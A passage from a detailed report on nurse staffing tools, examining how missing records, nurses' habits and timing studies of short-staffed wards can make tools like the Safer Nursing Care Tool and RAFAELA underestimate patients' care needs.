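| 20 | 2.9 | 27 of 86 | 3 of 86 |
| 40 | 2.1 | 56 of 86 | 7 of 86 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 74 of 82 | 31 of 82 |
| 180 | 1.0 | 73 of 77 | 53 of 77 |

The table lists more than 81 units because the researchers split units that moved or changed their patients during the year. Doubling the sample to 40 days clearly improves repeatability, and extending it further helps less. However, a longer sample does not restore needs that go unrecorded every day.

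The second part of the study compared the tool with the nurses' answers. Nurses reported enough staff for quality care on 78% of shifts, ranging from 24% to 100% across units, and care left undone on 5%. Each hour per patient day of registered-nurse staffing below the tool's estimate was associated with 11% lower odds of nurses reporting enough staff for quality care, 14% higher odds of care left undone, and 12% higher odds of missed breaks. The results for nursing assistants were similar.

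A shortfall of an hour per patient day is large. On a 30-bed ward it adds up to 30 hours a day, or four 7.5-hour nursing shifts. Yet if nurses on a unit are satisfied with 78% of shifts, an 11% reduction in the odds of satisfaction lowers that share only to about 76%. The tool measures something that nurses also perceive, but its measurements are only weakly related to their judgement.

Some of the weakness probably comes from the data. Nurses scored patients during ordinary shifts, less carefully than trained assessors would in a formal review. Several units in one hospital had swapped yes and no, apparently because of faulty training, and the researchers had to correct the answers. Leaving out that hospital made little difference to the results. The questions were also about the last shift, while the calculated shortfall covered 24 hours.

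As staffing rose, nurses' answers improved at about the same rate above the recommended level as below it. If that level were sufficient, the answers should have levelled off there. The researchers found no evidence that the level is optimal "in any meaningful sense". Estimates that are too low would produce this result, and under-recording is one possible cause of low estimates. But the result could also come from pooling units that reach "enough" at different staffing levels, because averaging over them would smooth out any levelling off. On surgical units, for example, the odds of reporting enough staff were 46% lower than on other units with the same calculated shortfall.

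Another weakness of the study is that the same group of nurses supplied both the patient scores and the verdicts on staffing. A nurse who feels overstretched might rate patients as more dependent and also report too few staff. The two measures would then be correlated even if the patients were no sicker than usual. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it explains their findings, because counting patients at each level is quite a different task from judging whether there were enough staff. Their main analysis also paired each day's first scores with answers given the next morning, often perhaps by a different nurse. But that nurse would still have worked on the same ward, with the same idea of normal staffing.

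### How RAFAELA turns judgement into a target

The English researchers used nurses' judgement to check a tool, whereas RAFAELA, a system Finnish researchers developed in the 1990s, uses that judgement to set the staffing level. *Exploring nurse managers’ perception of using the RAFAELA system* (Lillehol, Lønning and Andersen, 2017) describes the system's three components.

The first is the Oulu Patient Classification. Every day, nurses give each patient between one and four points in six areas:

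- planning and coordination of care
- breathing, circulation and symptoms of disease
- nutrition and medication
- hygiene and excretion
- activity and movement
- teaching, guidance and follow-up

A patient can have between 6 and 24 points. The second component is a daily count of the nurses who provided the care. Dividing the ward's total points by this number gives the workload per nurse. Lillehol and colleagues quote an example in which ten nurses share 240 points, or 24 each.

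To decide whether 24 is too many, the system uses a third component, the Professional Assessment of Optimal Nursing Care Intensity Level. Nurses rate whether a shift had enough staff for the care their patients needed. Analysts then fit a regression line to the ratings and the points per nurse, and the unit's target is the workload where the line crosses "optimal".

The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. Suppose that 0 means optimal and positive ratings mean that the workload was too heavy. Nurses on one ward give an average rating of −0.8 on days with 16 points per nurse, 0 on days with 20, and 0.8 on days with 24. The line is

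rating = 0.2 × (points per nurse − 20),

so the target is 20 points per nurse. A day with 240 points calls for 12 nurses, and the ward with ten was two short.

Because every unit has its own line, the target can reflect work that the six areas miss, such as the extra walking on a ward with a long corridor. It can just as easily reflect habit. Suppose that nurses have worked with 24 points each for so many years that they now rate every shift 0.8 lower. The line then crosses zero at 24, and the estimated need is ten nurses, the number the ward already has. This can happen even if the patient scores are complete, because the existing staffing enters the estimate through the target.

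RAFAELA has a better research record than most systems. *Using a new interrater reliability method* calls it one of the few that meet the criteria for validity and reliability testing, and Griffiths and colleagues' review describes its research programme as an exception in a field of one-off tools. In Dutch university hospitals preparing to introduce it, however, too few nurses took part in rating staffing adequacy, and reliable scoring was hard to achieve. The 12 Norwegian nurse managers whom Lillehol and colleagues interviewed valued its reports in budget discussions, but they had to keep checking that staff classified every patient. They also pointed out that the system counts a new graduate and a nurse with decades of experience as the same resource.

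Finnish studies found that patient outcomes, including mortality, were better still when staffing exceeded the level nurses judged optimal. Griffiths and colleagues regard this as consistent with the idea that past staffing levels shaped nurses' expectations. The finding doesn't prove that, because a nurse might reasonably call a shift optimal even if one more colleague would have helped the patients.

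### Nurses' judgement as a reference standard

Researchers treat nurses' judgement as the standard largely because they lack a better one. Griffiths and colleagues chose it for the SNCT study because they had found no evidence that any tool was more accurate. Their review cites five recent validation studies that tested tools by correlation, and four of these in effect used nurses' judgement as the criterion. Many tools also incorporate that judgement, since expert panels often set the weights.

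There is also a positive argument for using nurses' judgement, made by van der Mark, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) in *The Associations Between Nurses' Perceived Adequacy of Staffing and Quality of Nursing*. They say most tools try to add up the causes of work, such as dependency, admissions and the number of patients. The total is valid only if the list is complete, but much nursing work is invisible or tangled up with other tasks. A nurse can instead start from the effects, such as whether she finished the care, had a break and still has some energy left at the end of the shift. These depend on all the causes together, including any missing from the list.

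In England and Wales, Allen and colleagues heard examples of work that staffing tools miss. A divisional director of nursing described a bed that three patients might occupy in one day, each having an operation. A tool that counts patients at fixed times would miss much of the work this causes. The researchers also criticise the SNCT and its Welsh counterpart for leaving out organisation and coordination. This criticism is slightly overstated for the SNCT, because its multipliers include an average amount of time for work away from the bedside. The SNCT therefore accounts for a typical amount of such work, but not for an unusually large amount on a particular ward.

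Van der Mark and colleagues built a 13-item questionnaire on these principles, the Nurse Perceived Adequacy of Staffing Scale. Scores range from about −3 (extremely tight staffing) to +3 (extremely generous). On 15 wards in three Dutch hospitals, nurses completed it 1,550 times at the end of their shifts and rated the quality of care and their enjoyment of the job out of ten. When the staffing score was one point higher, the quality rating was 0.97 higher and the enjoyment rating 1.04 higher. The items on energy, keeping to protocols and having adequate breaks had the strongest associations.

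The questionnaire is internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely answers to different items go together) of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. But one nurse answered all the questions about a shift at one sitting, so a bad mood could lower the scores for staffing, quality and enjoyment at once. A serious limitation is that the researchers could not separate differences between nurses from differences between shifts with their data.

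#### The Swiss ratings

Ketzer, Musy and colleagues (2026) made that separation in *Nurse-perceived workload, staffing, and patient turnover*, using routine data from 2015 to 2019 from five internal medicine units in a large Swiss hospital. At the end of each shift, nurses could rate their workload on a five-point scale from very low to very high. The data covered 131 registered nurses and 42,035 nurse-shifts (one nurse working one shift). The researchers counted the top two ratings as high workload.

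About 31% of the variation in ratings was between individual nurses and 1% was between units (intraclass correlations of 0.31 and 0.01). Some nurses regularly found the work heavy where others did not. The researchers had no information about the nurses themselves, so they could not say whether experience, tolerance or something else was responsible.

The ratings did vary with circumstances. Each patient who arrived during a shift raised the odds of a high rating by 29%, and each additional patient on the unit raised them by 24%. Nurses who worked more than ten hours had about eight times the odds of those who worked eight to nine. This last result is useful because the hours came from the staffing system, not from the nurse's opinion, although people also stay late for other reasons. When staffing was 10% above the expected level, the odds of a high rating were only about 2% lower.

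"Expected" staffing here means a unit's usual staffing for that type of shift, which the researchers calculated separately for weekdays and weekends. A unit that had been short of nurses for all five years would still count as normally staffed. The study can therefore show how nurses react when staffing differs from the usual level, but not whether that level was adequate.

All the measured features of a shift together explained 8.5% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the identity of the nurse and the unit raised this to 56%. The researchers then trained a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict high workload from staffing, patient numbers, comorbidity, arrivals and departures. On 8,407 held-out nurse-shifts, its AUC was 0.59, meaning it had a 59% chance of scoring a randomly chosen high-workload shift above one without high workload. Guessing would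 give 50%. The regression model had an AUC of 0.80, but it could use the identity of the nurse and was tested on the same data used to fit it.

A low AUC could mean that the routine data leave out much of what makes a shift hard, or that the ratings depend heavily on who gives them. The clustering suggests that the second explains much of the low AUC. Either explanation is discouraging for anyone hoping to train a staffing model on nurses' ratings instead of patient scores.

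A quarter of the ratings (10,687) were missing. The share varied from 17% to 48% between units and was higher at night (32%) than in the morning (23%). In the main analysis, the researchers coded every missing rating as "not high", so 22.9% of all ratings counted as high workload. Among the ratings nurses entered, the figure is about 31%.

Ketzer and colleagues repeated the regression without the shifts that had no rating, and the associations barely changed. That is reassuring about the effects of admissions and staffing, but it doesn't show what the missing ratings would have been. If nurses tend to skip the rating on their worst shifts, the original analysis counts those shifts as manageable and the repeat leaves them out, so the problem shows up in neither. The same pressure that produces gaps in patients' charts could also produce gaps in the nurses' ratings that researchers use to check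 the charts.

#### Individual opinions and shared habits

A South Korean study, *Relationships between Alternative Nurse Staffing Level Measurements and Nurses' Perceptions* (Hong, Chung and Jo, 2023), points to the same limits. It compared three measures of staffing on six wards over four weeks. One was the number of patients per nurse. The other two accounted for patients' care requirements, one through weighted scores and the other through hours of care. Ninety nurses rated whether staffing was adequate, how tired they were and how good the care had been.

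Models using the simple ratio explained 14% to 18% of the variation in these opinions, and models using the other two measures explained 19% to 31%. All the models also included patient turnover, nurses' experience and whether it was a weekend. Classifying patients therefore adds some information, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

Averaging over many nurses can reduce the effect of personal differences. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* averages nurses' answers about whether their workload is safe, and reports a reliability of 0.74 for the hospital averages. An average can be fairly stable even when individual answers differ a lot, so this is consistent with the Swiss results.

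Averaging does not correct habits that nurses share. If everyone on a ward has got used to thin staffing, the average will be stable but too low. The Swiss units differed little, which would fit this explanation, because nurses who judge each shift against what is normal on their own unit would give similar ratings everywhere. But there were only five units, all in the same specialty and with fairly similar daytime staffing, so there may have been little difference to find.

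The effect of such a habit can have the same algebra as under-recording. Suppose that nurses' judgement of need lies somewhere between true need and the staffing they are used to:

judged need = (1 − a)n + as,

where a is the strength of the habit. On the ward with a need of 100 and staffing of 79, an a of 0.8 gives a judged need of 83. The estimate from the ward's incomplete records was also 83. A validation study on this ward would find that the tool and the nurses agree almost perfectly, although both are 17% too low.

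If a is 0.3, the nurses would put the need at 94, which is still too low but much closer than the records. A hospital that calibrated its tool to their judgement would then get more accurate estimates. So the case for using nurses' judgement as a standard depends on whether habit distorts it less than missing entries distort the charts. The studies of SNCT, RAFAELA and the Swiss ratings cannot show this, because the researchers did not know how much care the patients needed.

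## Timing studies and the weights they produce

Staffing weights can be based on timed care instead of nurses' opinions. Researchers time the care patients receive, average the times across patients of the same kind, and convert the averages into staff numbers. The results describe the care nurses gave with the staff available, even though they look more objective than ratings of whether a shift had enough nurses.

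### How observers time care

In continuous observation, an observer follows one nurse and notes when each task starts and ends. This measures how long individual tasks take, but it can require one observer per nurse. According to Griffiths and colleagues, designers often set task times by expert consensus instead, probably partly because so much observation is needed.

Work sampling needs fewer observers. At fixed intervals, they note what each nurse is doing, and each note counts as one interval of work. Hong and colleagues used this method on the six Korean wards where they also collected nurses' opinions. Every ten minutes, for four days on each ward, senior nursing students recorded what each registered nurse was doing, making about 12,000 observations of work. Direct care took 31% of the time, indirect care such as charting and handover 57%, and general ward tasks 11%. Entering and looking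 up data accounted for 41% of all working time.

The students noted which patient was receiving direct care, but they could not tell how much charting time went to each patient. The researchers therefore divided indirect time, such as charting, among patients in proportion to their direct care. Under this rule, a patient who gets less care than he needs is also credited with less charting time, and the difference is credited to other patients.

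The cheapest method is to ask nurses how long tasks take. Rodríguez-Suárez, Rodríguez-Álvaro and colleagues reviewed a few studies in *Use of the Nursing Interventions Classification and Nurses' Workloads* (2022). In one, American orthopaedic nurses reported times that agreed with published standards for only 11 of 45 interventions. The review is inconsistent about whether their times for the others were mostly longer or shorter than the standards.

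All three methods have trouble with overlapping work. A nurse who checks a patient's breathing while washing him is doing two jobs at once, but a timing study usually counts only the wash.

### From minutes to staff numbers

Keith Hurst, a researcher at Leeds University, built the database behind the Safer Nursing Care Tool. His *Selecting and Applying Methods for Estimating the Size and Mix of Nursing Teams* (2003) shows how to turn minutes into nursing posts. The example uses more than 3,000 hours of observation on 83 British medical wards. A table applies those times to a ward with 25 patients, and adds the times from 54 wards for older people.

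| Dependency category | Patients | Daily minutes of direct care each, medical wards | Daily minutes of direct care each, wards for older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (almost independent) | 5 | 46 | 26 |
| 2 | 10 | 106 | 79 |
| 3 | 7 | 197 | 154 |
| 4 (dependent for most or all needs) | 3 | 336 | 214 |
| Total for the ward | 25 | 3,677 | 2,640 |

With the medical times, the ward's patients receive about 61 hours of direct care a day. Nurses on the medical wards spent 42% of their time on direct care, so Hurst divides by 0.42 to include their other work. That gives 146 hours a day, or 1,022 a week. Subtracting 10% for breaks and adding 22% for leave and sickness brings the total to 1,122 hours, or 30 WTE. The same steps for a single patient give a multiplier of 0.37 WTE in the lowest category and 2.7 in the highest.

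Dividing direct care by its share of nurses' time gives the total time that the observed nurses worked. For a ward with an average mix of patients, the method therefore returns roughly the average staffing of the wards in the study. Hurst's figures support this. The medical wards had 1.35 WTE per occupied bed, or about 34 for 25 patients. The timing method gives 30, and would give 33 without the deduction for breaks. The timings help to share staff between wards whose patients need different amounts of care, but the overall staffing level comes from the number of staff hospitals already employed.

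The last column of the table shows how much the choice of wards matters. The most dependent patients received 36% less direct care on wards for older people than on medical wards. If the 25 patients were staffed using the times and allowances from wards for older people, they would need about 21 WTE instead of 30. Some of this may be a real difference in need, since patients in the same category can require different treatments. But it could also reflect thinner staffing on wards for older people, and the timings cannot show how much each contributes.

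### How much the times vary

Averages also hide a lot of variation. Griffiths and colleagues single out a Belgian research programme led by Myny for reporting it. The programme estimated a standard time for "partial help with hygienic care in bed", with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 21.2 minutes. Such an interval normally describes uncertainty about the average, and would be wide if there were few observations. Griffiths and colleagues could not easily determine the number of observations, but they attribute the width mainly to real variation between cases. The figures for settling a bedridden patient are easier to interpret. The middle half of the times lay between 5 and 25.75 minutes, so the slowest quarter took at least five times as long as the quickest quarter.

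Hong and colleagues provide similar figures for a system that classifies whole patients. Registered nurses gave an average of 2.35 hours of care per patient day, with a standard deviation of 1.89. The average rose from 1.81 hours in the group classified as needing the least care to 3.22 in the group classified as needing the most, but the standard deviation within the latter group was 2.65 hours, larger than the 1.41-hour difference between the two averages.

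On a 30-bed ward, much of this variation would cancel out. If patients' needs were independent, the daily total would average about 70 hours with a standard deviation of about 10, slightly more than one nurse's eight-hour shift. Sampling every ten minutes adds noise, so the true variation is probably smaller, but it would be larger if patients tended to get worse at the same time, as in an outbreak of infection.

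### Timing a short-staffed ward

Suppose a dependent patient needs 20 minutes for a wash. The ward is short of nurses, so those on shift skip mouth care and skin cream and finish in 14. An observer with an accurate stopwatch records 14 minutes, and the hospital adopts that as its standard. For 18 such patients, it allows 252 minutes a day instead of the 360 they need. If the ward gets those 252 minutes, the tool rates it as fully staffed, and the next timing study will record 14 minutes again.

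In the feedback loop model, k is 1 because a timing study measures the care given and leaves out any care that was missing. If the budget covers less than the full estimate, the standard therefore falls with every new study. More observers or longer studies would make the estimate of 14 more precise but no closer to 20.

The Belgian interval for help with hygiene includes both 14 and 20 minutes, so a hospital averaging 14 minutes would have no reason to think its figure unusual.

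Nurses might instead wash seven patients out of ten properly and not get to the other three. Each wash then takes 20 minutes, but the average across all ten patients is still 14 minutes. A timed-task system could get this right, because it multiplies the time per wash by the number of washes on the care plan. A classification system that averages all the care each patient received would set its weight too low.

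Shortages can also distort the relative weights of different patients. A patient who needs 100 minutes of basic care and 20 of medicines needs 1.5 times as much time as one who needs 20 and 60. If nurses give all the medicines but cut basic care by 30%, the patients receive 90 and 74 minutes, and the ratio falls to 1.2. A tool built on these timings would assign too few staff to wards with many dependent patients, even if the hospital's total were correct.

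The Korean study shows how the time nurses spend on patients can be mistaken for the time patients need. Hong and colleagues multiplied the number of patients in each group by the hours nurses were observed giving them, and called the result "demanded nursing hours". It came to 7.6 hours per nurse per day, unsurprisingly close to an eight-hour shift, since the hours came from nurses working those shifts. The nurses still rated their wards as short of staff, at 3.4 on weekdays and 1.7 at weekends on a scale from zero (optimal) to ten (the worst shortage).

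Delivered time can also be too high. Nurses with few patients may spend longer on each, and Hurst notes that some wards cost twice as much per occupied bed as similar ones without any obvious gain in quality. The value of delivered time as a reference standard therefore depends on the staffing of the wards where observers measured it.

### Using only wards that pass a quality check

The obvious remedy is to time care only on good wards. The Safer Nursing Care Tool's multipliers originally rested on professional judgement. In a later article, Hurst and colleagues explain that it was hard to tell whether wards staffed by those multipliers would give good or poor care, so a project group recalculated them with data from "best practice" wards.

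The data came from Hurst's UK Nursing Database. According to the Shelford Group's 2013 pack, it then covered 1,000 wards that had reached a set quality rating, and about 119,000 nursing interventions for almost 2,800 patients. In October 2012, staff made 40,000 "dual assessments", using both the database and the tool, to update the multipliers. The review behind this update took into account that registered nurses were spending less time on direct care and support workers more. If a shortage of registered nurses caused that change, the update treated an effect of the shortage as normal practice.

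Cookson and McGovern describe the quality check in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Nurse Staffing and Skill Mix on Nurse Sensitive Outcomes* (2014), a report for England's health guidance body, NICE. An independent auditor assesses each ward over a month. Observers record nursing activity in ten-minute cycles over two early, two late and two night shifts. The assessment also draws on interviews with patients, relatives and staff, on the nursing records, and on an inspection of the ward. The scores cover five things:

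- how well staff assessed patients' needs
- how well care addressed those needs
- how far staff carried out the care plan
- how well they recorded patients' progress
- the ward's fabric and resources

This examination should catch wards where care is visibly poor, but none of its scores compares the number of staff with the number required. Two of the scores also depend heavily on paperwork, so a ward could score well on carrying out its care plans because hurried nurses had written short ones.

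Cookson and McGovern tested whether the scores were related to staffing, using 393 samples from adult wards in England. One more full-time post per occupied bed, an increase of about 70% on the average, was associated with an overall score only 1.0 percentage point higher (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 2.9). Only the score for recording patients' progress rose significantly with staffing. So if better-staffed wards do better on the check at all, it may be mainly because they keep better notes.

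Leary, Tomai and colleagues (2017), in *Nurse staffing levels and outcomes*, also found no correlation between quality scores and staffing in the same database, and none between the scores and particular activities, such as helping patients to eat and drink. Because the data overlap, their result hardly counts as independent confirmation. Hospitals volunteer their wards for the database, and the researchers warn that the data vary in quality and regularity.

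The lack of correlation does not prove that understaffed wards pass. If hospitals give more nurses to wards with sicker patients, the extra staff may only keep quality equal to that on other wards, which would hide their benefit. Cookson and McGovern could adjust for dependency but had no measure of acuity. At a separate hospital trust, they found a correlation of 0.90 between acuity and staffing. However, Hurst acknowledges that "some understaffed wards achieve high-quality care and vice-versa". The check therefore cannot guarantee that the timings come from wards with enough nurses.

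A partial filter would still help. If half the wards that pass give the full 20 minutes for a wash and half give 14, the standard becomes 17 minutes. The remaining error is hard to estimate because it depends on how many of the passing wards were short of staff, and by how much. The multipliers have changed since 2013, but the same uncertainty would apply to any new set of observed wards.

### Expert time standards

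Experts can say how long care should take when nurses do all of it. The Nursing Interventions Classification, an international catalogue of nursing work, assigns each intervention to a time band, such as 16–30 minutes, based on the judgement of professionals who know the intervention. But these times also take cost into account. According to Rodríguez-Suárez and colleagues, the time should be long enough to carry out the intervention without making it unreasonably expensive.

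One of the studies in their review compared such a standard with practice. Trovó and colleagues looked at 200 patient transfers, for which the catalogue allows 16–30 minutes. Nurses took between 9 and 12 minutes on average and nursing assistants between 7 and 11. But in 46% of transfers, staff left out parts of the handover of clinical information and documents, and in up to 39% they neglected patients' care needs. Trovó and colleagues thought the missing work would have increased the workload by up to 29%. Adding that to the longest average, 12.2 minutes, gives 15.7 minutes, just under the catalogue's minimum. In this case the experts' standard seems closer than the measured times to the time needed for complete care, though it may be somewhat high.

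Like the nurses in the previous section, experts who have worked with too few staff for years may think 14 minutes is a normal time for a wash. Their estimates are most useful if they list the parts of a task before estimating its length, because they are then less likely to forget a part such as mouth care.

Adding categories of care to a tool can greatly change its estimate. The new tool mentioned earlier that doubled the estimated nursing requirement was the Workload Intensity Measurement System, developed by Hoi and colleagues in Singapore. It included more categories of care than the existing tool and revised the timings. The old tool may have left out half the work, or the new one may have counted some of it twice or allowed too much time for it. The only way to tell would be to check whether patients on wards staffed at the old level were missing the additional care.

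### Simulation and the case of US nursing homes

Simulation starts from a list of necessary care and estimates how many staff are needed to finish it. The computer gives each patient a schedule of tasks, assigns the tasks to a set number of staff and counts what remains undone. The analyst then adds staff until omissions fall to an acceptable level. The resulting estimate includes care that nurses skip altogether. It also allows for tasks that are needed at the same time, as when three people need the toilet after breakfast, which a simple sum of minutes ignores. Griffiths and colleagues cite two modelling studies in which, for similar reasons, the best staffing level was above the average demand.

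Simulation can be compared with observed practice in American nursing homes. In 2006 and 2007, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates the homes, ran a time study called STRIVE. Staff in 205 homes in 15 states recorded the time they spent on residents. CMS averaged the minutes for residents with similar conditions and used the averages to calculate each home's "expected" staffing for its public star ratings. In 2024 it switched to a newer index of residents' needs. Its nursing weights are also based on the STRIVE times.

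"Expected" hours in this system are those typical of the homes in the study. They are a reasonable basis for comparing homes, since an error that lowered every expected figure by the same percentage would not change how the homes rank. But a home can meet its expected hours and still have too few staff to give residents all the help they need.

In 2016, John Schnelle and colleagues simulated the work of nurse aides, who do most of the washing, dressing and feeding. The simulation combined federal data on how much help residents needed in more than 13,500 nursing homes with the time each kind of help takes. To keep omitted care below 10%, a home with a light workload needed 2.8 hours of aide time per resident per day, and one with a heavy workload needed 3.6. The homes reported averages of 2.3 to 2.5 hours, whatever their workload, and staffing was only weakly correlated with workload (0.11).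 Homes with heavy workloads therefore reported, on average, at most 70% of the aide time the simulation found they needed.

In 2024, CMS adopted a federal minimum of 2.45 hours of aide time, less than the simulation gave for even a light workload. Federal courts struck the rule down in 2025, and CMS repealed it that December.

The simulated figures also depend on assumptions rather than measuring need directly. The 10% limit on omissions is a choice, and a stricter limit would require more staff. Schnelle and colleagues also made optimistic assumptions about how efficiently aides work, which would make their estimates too low. The most important inputs, the task times, still have to come from experts or observation. If they come from hurried staff, a simulation could schedule a wash for every patient and still allow six minutes too little for each one.

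## Observational studies of missing records and inflated scores

When a ward is short of nurses, its records can understate a patient's need in four ways. Nurses may not give the care, or they may give it and never chart it, chart it hours later, or chart it so briefly that the work looks smaller than it was. A wash charted at the end of the shift is missing from a midday score but not from a 20-day audit, while a wash that nobody gave is missing from both. Most studies can't tell these cases apart because they start from the chart, which has the same gap whether the care wasn't given or wasn't recorded.

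### Vital signs in an English hospital

Missing records of vital signs, such as pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate, can be studied on an unusually large scale because hospitals have rules about when each set is due. In *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs*, Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.86 million sets taken between April 2012 and March 2015 on 32 medical and surgical wards in one hospital in the south of England. They linked these to each ward's daily rosters.

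The hospital scheduled observations by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal readings. A patient with a score of 0 was due another set of observations within 12 hours, a patient with a score of 2 within six hours, and sicker patients sooner. Redfern and colleagues called an observation delayed if it was overdue by more than 33% of the interval, and missed if overdue by more than 67%. An observation due in an hour counted as delayed after 80 minutes and as missed after 100.

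| | All observations | Observations due after a score above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed (including missed) | 31.3% | 53.5% |
| Missed | 17.1% | 44% |
| Change in missed observations per extra registered-nurse hour per patient day | 1.7% fewer | 1.8% fewer |
| Change per extra assistant hour per patient day | 4.6% fewer | No change |

The sickest patients had by far the most missed observations, although the definition of "missed" accounts for some of the difference. An observation counts as missed when it is more than 40 minutes late for a patient due hourly checks, but more than eight hours late for a patient due a check every 12 hours.

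Staffing had a small effect on missed observations. Wards averaged 4.75 registered-nurse hours per patient day, so one more hour would be an increase of about a fifth, which is more than staffing on a ward usually varies from day to day. With that extra hour, nurses would miss about 168 of every 1,000 observations instead of 171. For the sickest patients, the share missed would fall by less than one percentage point.

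Differences between wards were much larger. Nurses missed 5.5% of observations on the surgical high-care ward and 45% on the neurological rehabilitation ward, under the same protocol. Redfern and colleagues think clinical judgement explains most of the missed observations. The recommended intervals rest on expert opinion, and a nurse may reasonably leave a stable patient asleep. Some patients were also away from the ward for a scan or an operation. *Temporal patterns in vital sign recording within and across general hospital wards* (2022) points to another cause, which is that nurses tend to take observations in rounds. The paper suggests that wards with many patients on short intervals could have fewer late observations if they did four rounds instead of three.

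The true effect of staffing may be larger than the estimate, because managers may have sent extra nurses to wards where more patients needed help with washing or eating. Redfern and colleagues adjusted for admissions and the proportion of sicker patients, but they had no data on this kind of help. *Motif discovery in hospital ward vital signs observation networks* (2024) identified 19 studies of how often staff record vital signs, several of which also linked lapses to staffing levels or shift length.

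A gap in these data could mean that nobody checked the patient or that nobody entered the readings. Either way, it can hide a rise in acuity. Suppose a patient scores 2 at 10 am, so the next set of readings is due by 4 pm. At 2 pm his condition worsens, and a nurse who checked him would now record a 7. No nurse reaches him until 9 pm, so until then software that reads the latest score counts him as fairly stable.

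The gap also hides the work he should have generated. If a score of 7 calls for hourly checks, a set taken on time at 4 pm would have led to four more by 8 pm. The study counts none of those four as missed, because the schedule follows the last recorded score. The measure therefore undercounts missed checks when a patient is deteriorating unseen. An audit with the Safer Nursing Care Tool would be less affected by the gap, since it uses the highest level in the previous 24 hours and would include the 9 pm reading the next day.

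These results are fairly reassuring for a staffing score based only on vital signs. A 20% increase in registered-nurse time lowers the share of observations missed from 17.1% to about 16.8%, so the feedback through this part of the record looks weak. But nurses who are short of time may keep taking vital signs and skip other work.

### What nurses say they leave undone

Surveys suggest that nurses leave some necessary care undone or give it late, which is known as missed care. Griffiths, Recio‐Saucedo and colleagues (2018), in *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care*, reviewed 18 studies of hospital wards. In surveys from 12 European countries, 88% of nurses said they had left some necessary care undone on their last shift. They most often skipped talking to patients and comforting them.

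In the most widely used American questionnaire, checking vital signs ranked 23rd of 24 items, ordered from most to least often missed, while full documentation ranked sixth. In the European questionnaire, adequate documentation was the third most neglected of 13 activities. When nurses are busy, the rest of the chart therefore probably suffers more than the records of vital signs.

Fourteen of the 18 studies found significantly more missed care where staffing was lower. Seven of the studies used data from the same European project, so that count somewhat overstates the evidence. Ball and colleagues found that English nurses with the fewest patients had 66% lower odds of reporting missed care than those with the most, although 75% of them still reported it, compared with 89% of nurses with the most patients.

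All 18 studies relied on people's recall. The European questionnaire asked which activities nurses had left undone because they lacked time, so the question assumed the cause. As in the Dutch staffing survey, the same nurses often supplied both measures. When Dabney and Kalisch instead asked 729 patients in two American hospitals, the patients' reports of late care correlated only weakly with registered-nurse hours (−0.14), and their reports of missed care overall did not correlate with those hours.

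The surveys can at least separate care from paperwork, because they include questions about each. Al-Kandari and Thomas surveyed 780 nurses in Kuwait and found that those on units with more registered nurses were more likely to report adequate documentation. But Griffiths and colleagues warn that nobody knew how closely reports of missed care matched actual omissions. They found no study that had used an objective measure. The vital-signs study began to fill that gap a year later.

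### Comparing the chart with what observers saw

Researchers have to watch nurses to find out whether they gave care without charting it. In *If it is not recorded, it has not been done!*, De Marinis, Piredda and colleagues (2010) observed the care of 21 patients having major abdominal surgery in an Italian hospital, then looked for the same activities in the nursing records and found only 40% of them. Nurses had recorded 47% of technical interventions, such as procedures, but only 3% of the teaching they gave patients.

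Omissions of this kind drive the feedback loop only when the share of work that nurses chart changes with the pressure on the ward. If nurses always charted 40% of their work, a hospital could set its weights accordingly, much as a tool can include an average allowance for work away from the bedside. De Marinis and colleagues found that the share did change, with records matching care significantly less well on days when nurses did more.

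In an invented example, nurses chart 40% of 100 activities on an ordinary day and 30% of 130 on a busy one, so the record contains 40 activities for the first day and 39 for the second. A score computed from the chart would show no increase in workload, although the nurses did 30% more. However, the Italian result concerns the amount of care given, not the number of nurses on duty. It also comes from only 21 patients and records kept more than 15 years ago.

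In a Belgian study, *Investigating the (mis)match between electronic health records and actual nursing work*, Vanthienen, Martin and Depaire (2026) followed one nurse per shift on a urology ward and a neurology ward for almost 120 hours in early 2024. The nurses carried out 1,435 interventions of 59 types and made 393 entries in the electronic records. These totals are not directly comparable, because one entry could cover several interventions or several patients.

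For 24 of the 59 types, the observer never saw a matching entry. A nurse from the wards confirmed that 12 of these never go into the record. Two of the most frequent were making the patient's surroundings safe, which the observed nurses did 79 times, and teaching colleagues and students. More staff would not fix these omissions, because the nurses were charting as the hospital expected.

The study also measured delay. Of 313 interventions that the observer could link to an entry, nurses charted 23% at the time and another 65% within ten minutes before or after. But these were mainly the easy cases, such as vital signs, which monitors sent straight to the record, and medicines, which nurses often entered before giving them. Nurses recorded help with washing, dressing and moving in an activity plan, often in one batch after a round of the ward. When Vanthienen and colleagues added 240 likely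 matches, mostly from these batches, 46% of entries were made more than ten minutes before or after the care. They had matched each intervention with the nearest possible entry, so the real delays may have been longer.

A score taken from the chart mid-morning would therefore include most of the medicines and observations but could miss much of the washing. It would make wards with dependent patients look less busy than they were. Some entries also hid differences in the work, since "administered medication" could mean a tablet or an intravenous drug, which takes longer and requires more skill. The researchers did not examine whether these problems got worse when the wards were short of nurses.

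Neither of these studies can detect care that patients needed and did not get. Imam, Maina and colleagues measured such missed care directly in eight Kenyan neonatal units (*Delivery of care in high mortality hospital settings*, 2025). They trained nutritionists to watch 597 babies for a total of 1,848 hours. The observers had lists of the tasks that national standards required for each baby's condition, and noted whether anyone did them. Nurses provided 32% of the expected care. Students, mothers and others provided 36%, and nobody provided the remaining 32%.

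These units were far shorter of staff than an English ward. The median nursing time available per baby in a 12-hour shift ranged from 19 to 72 minutes. Each extra hour of nurse or student time per baby raised the share of expected care that nurses and students gave by 3.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.3). When a mother feeds her baby, the nurse may have nothing to chart, even though the baby still needs feeding. Relatives who help at mealtimes on an adult ward could have the same effect on records.

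### Charting when short of staff

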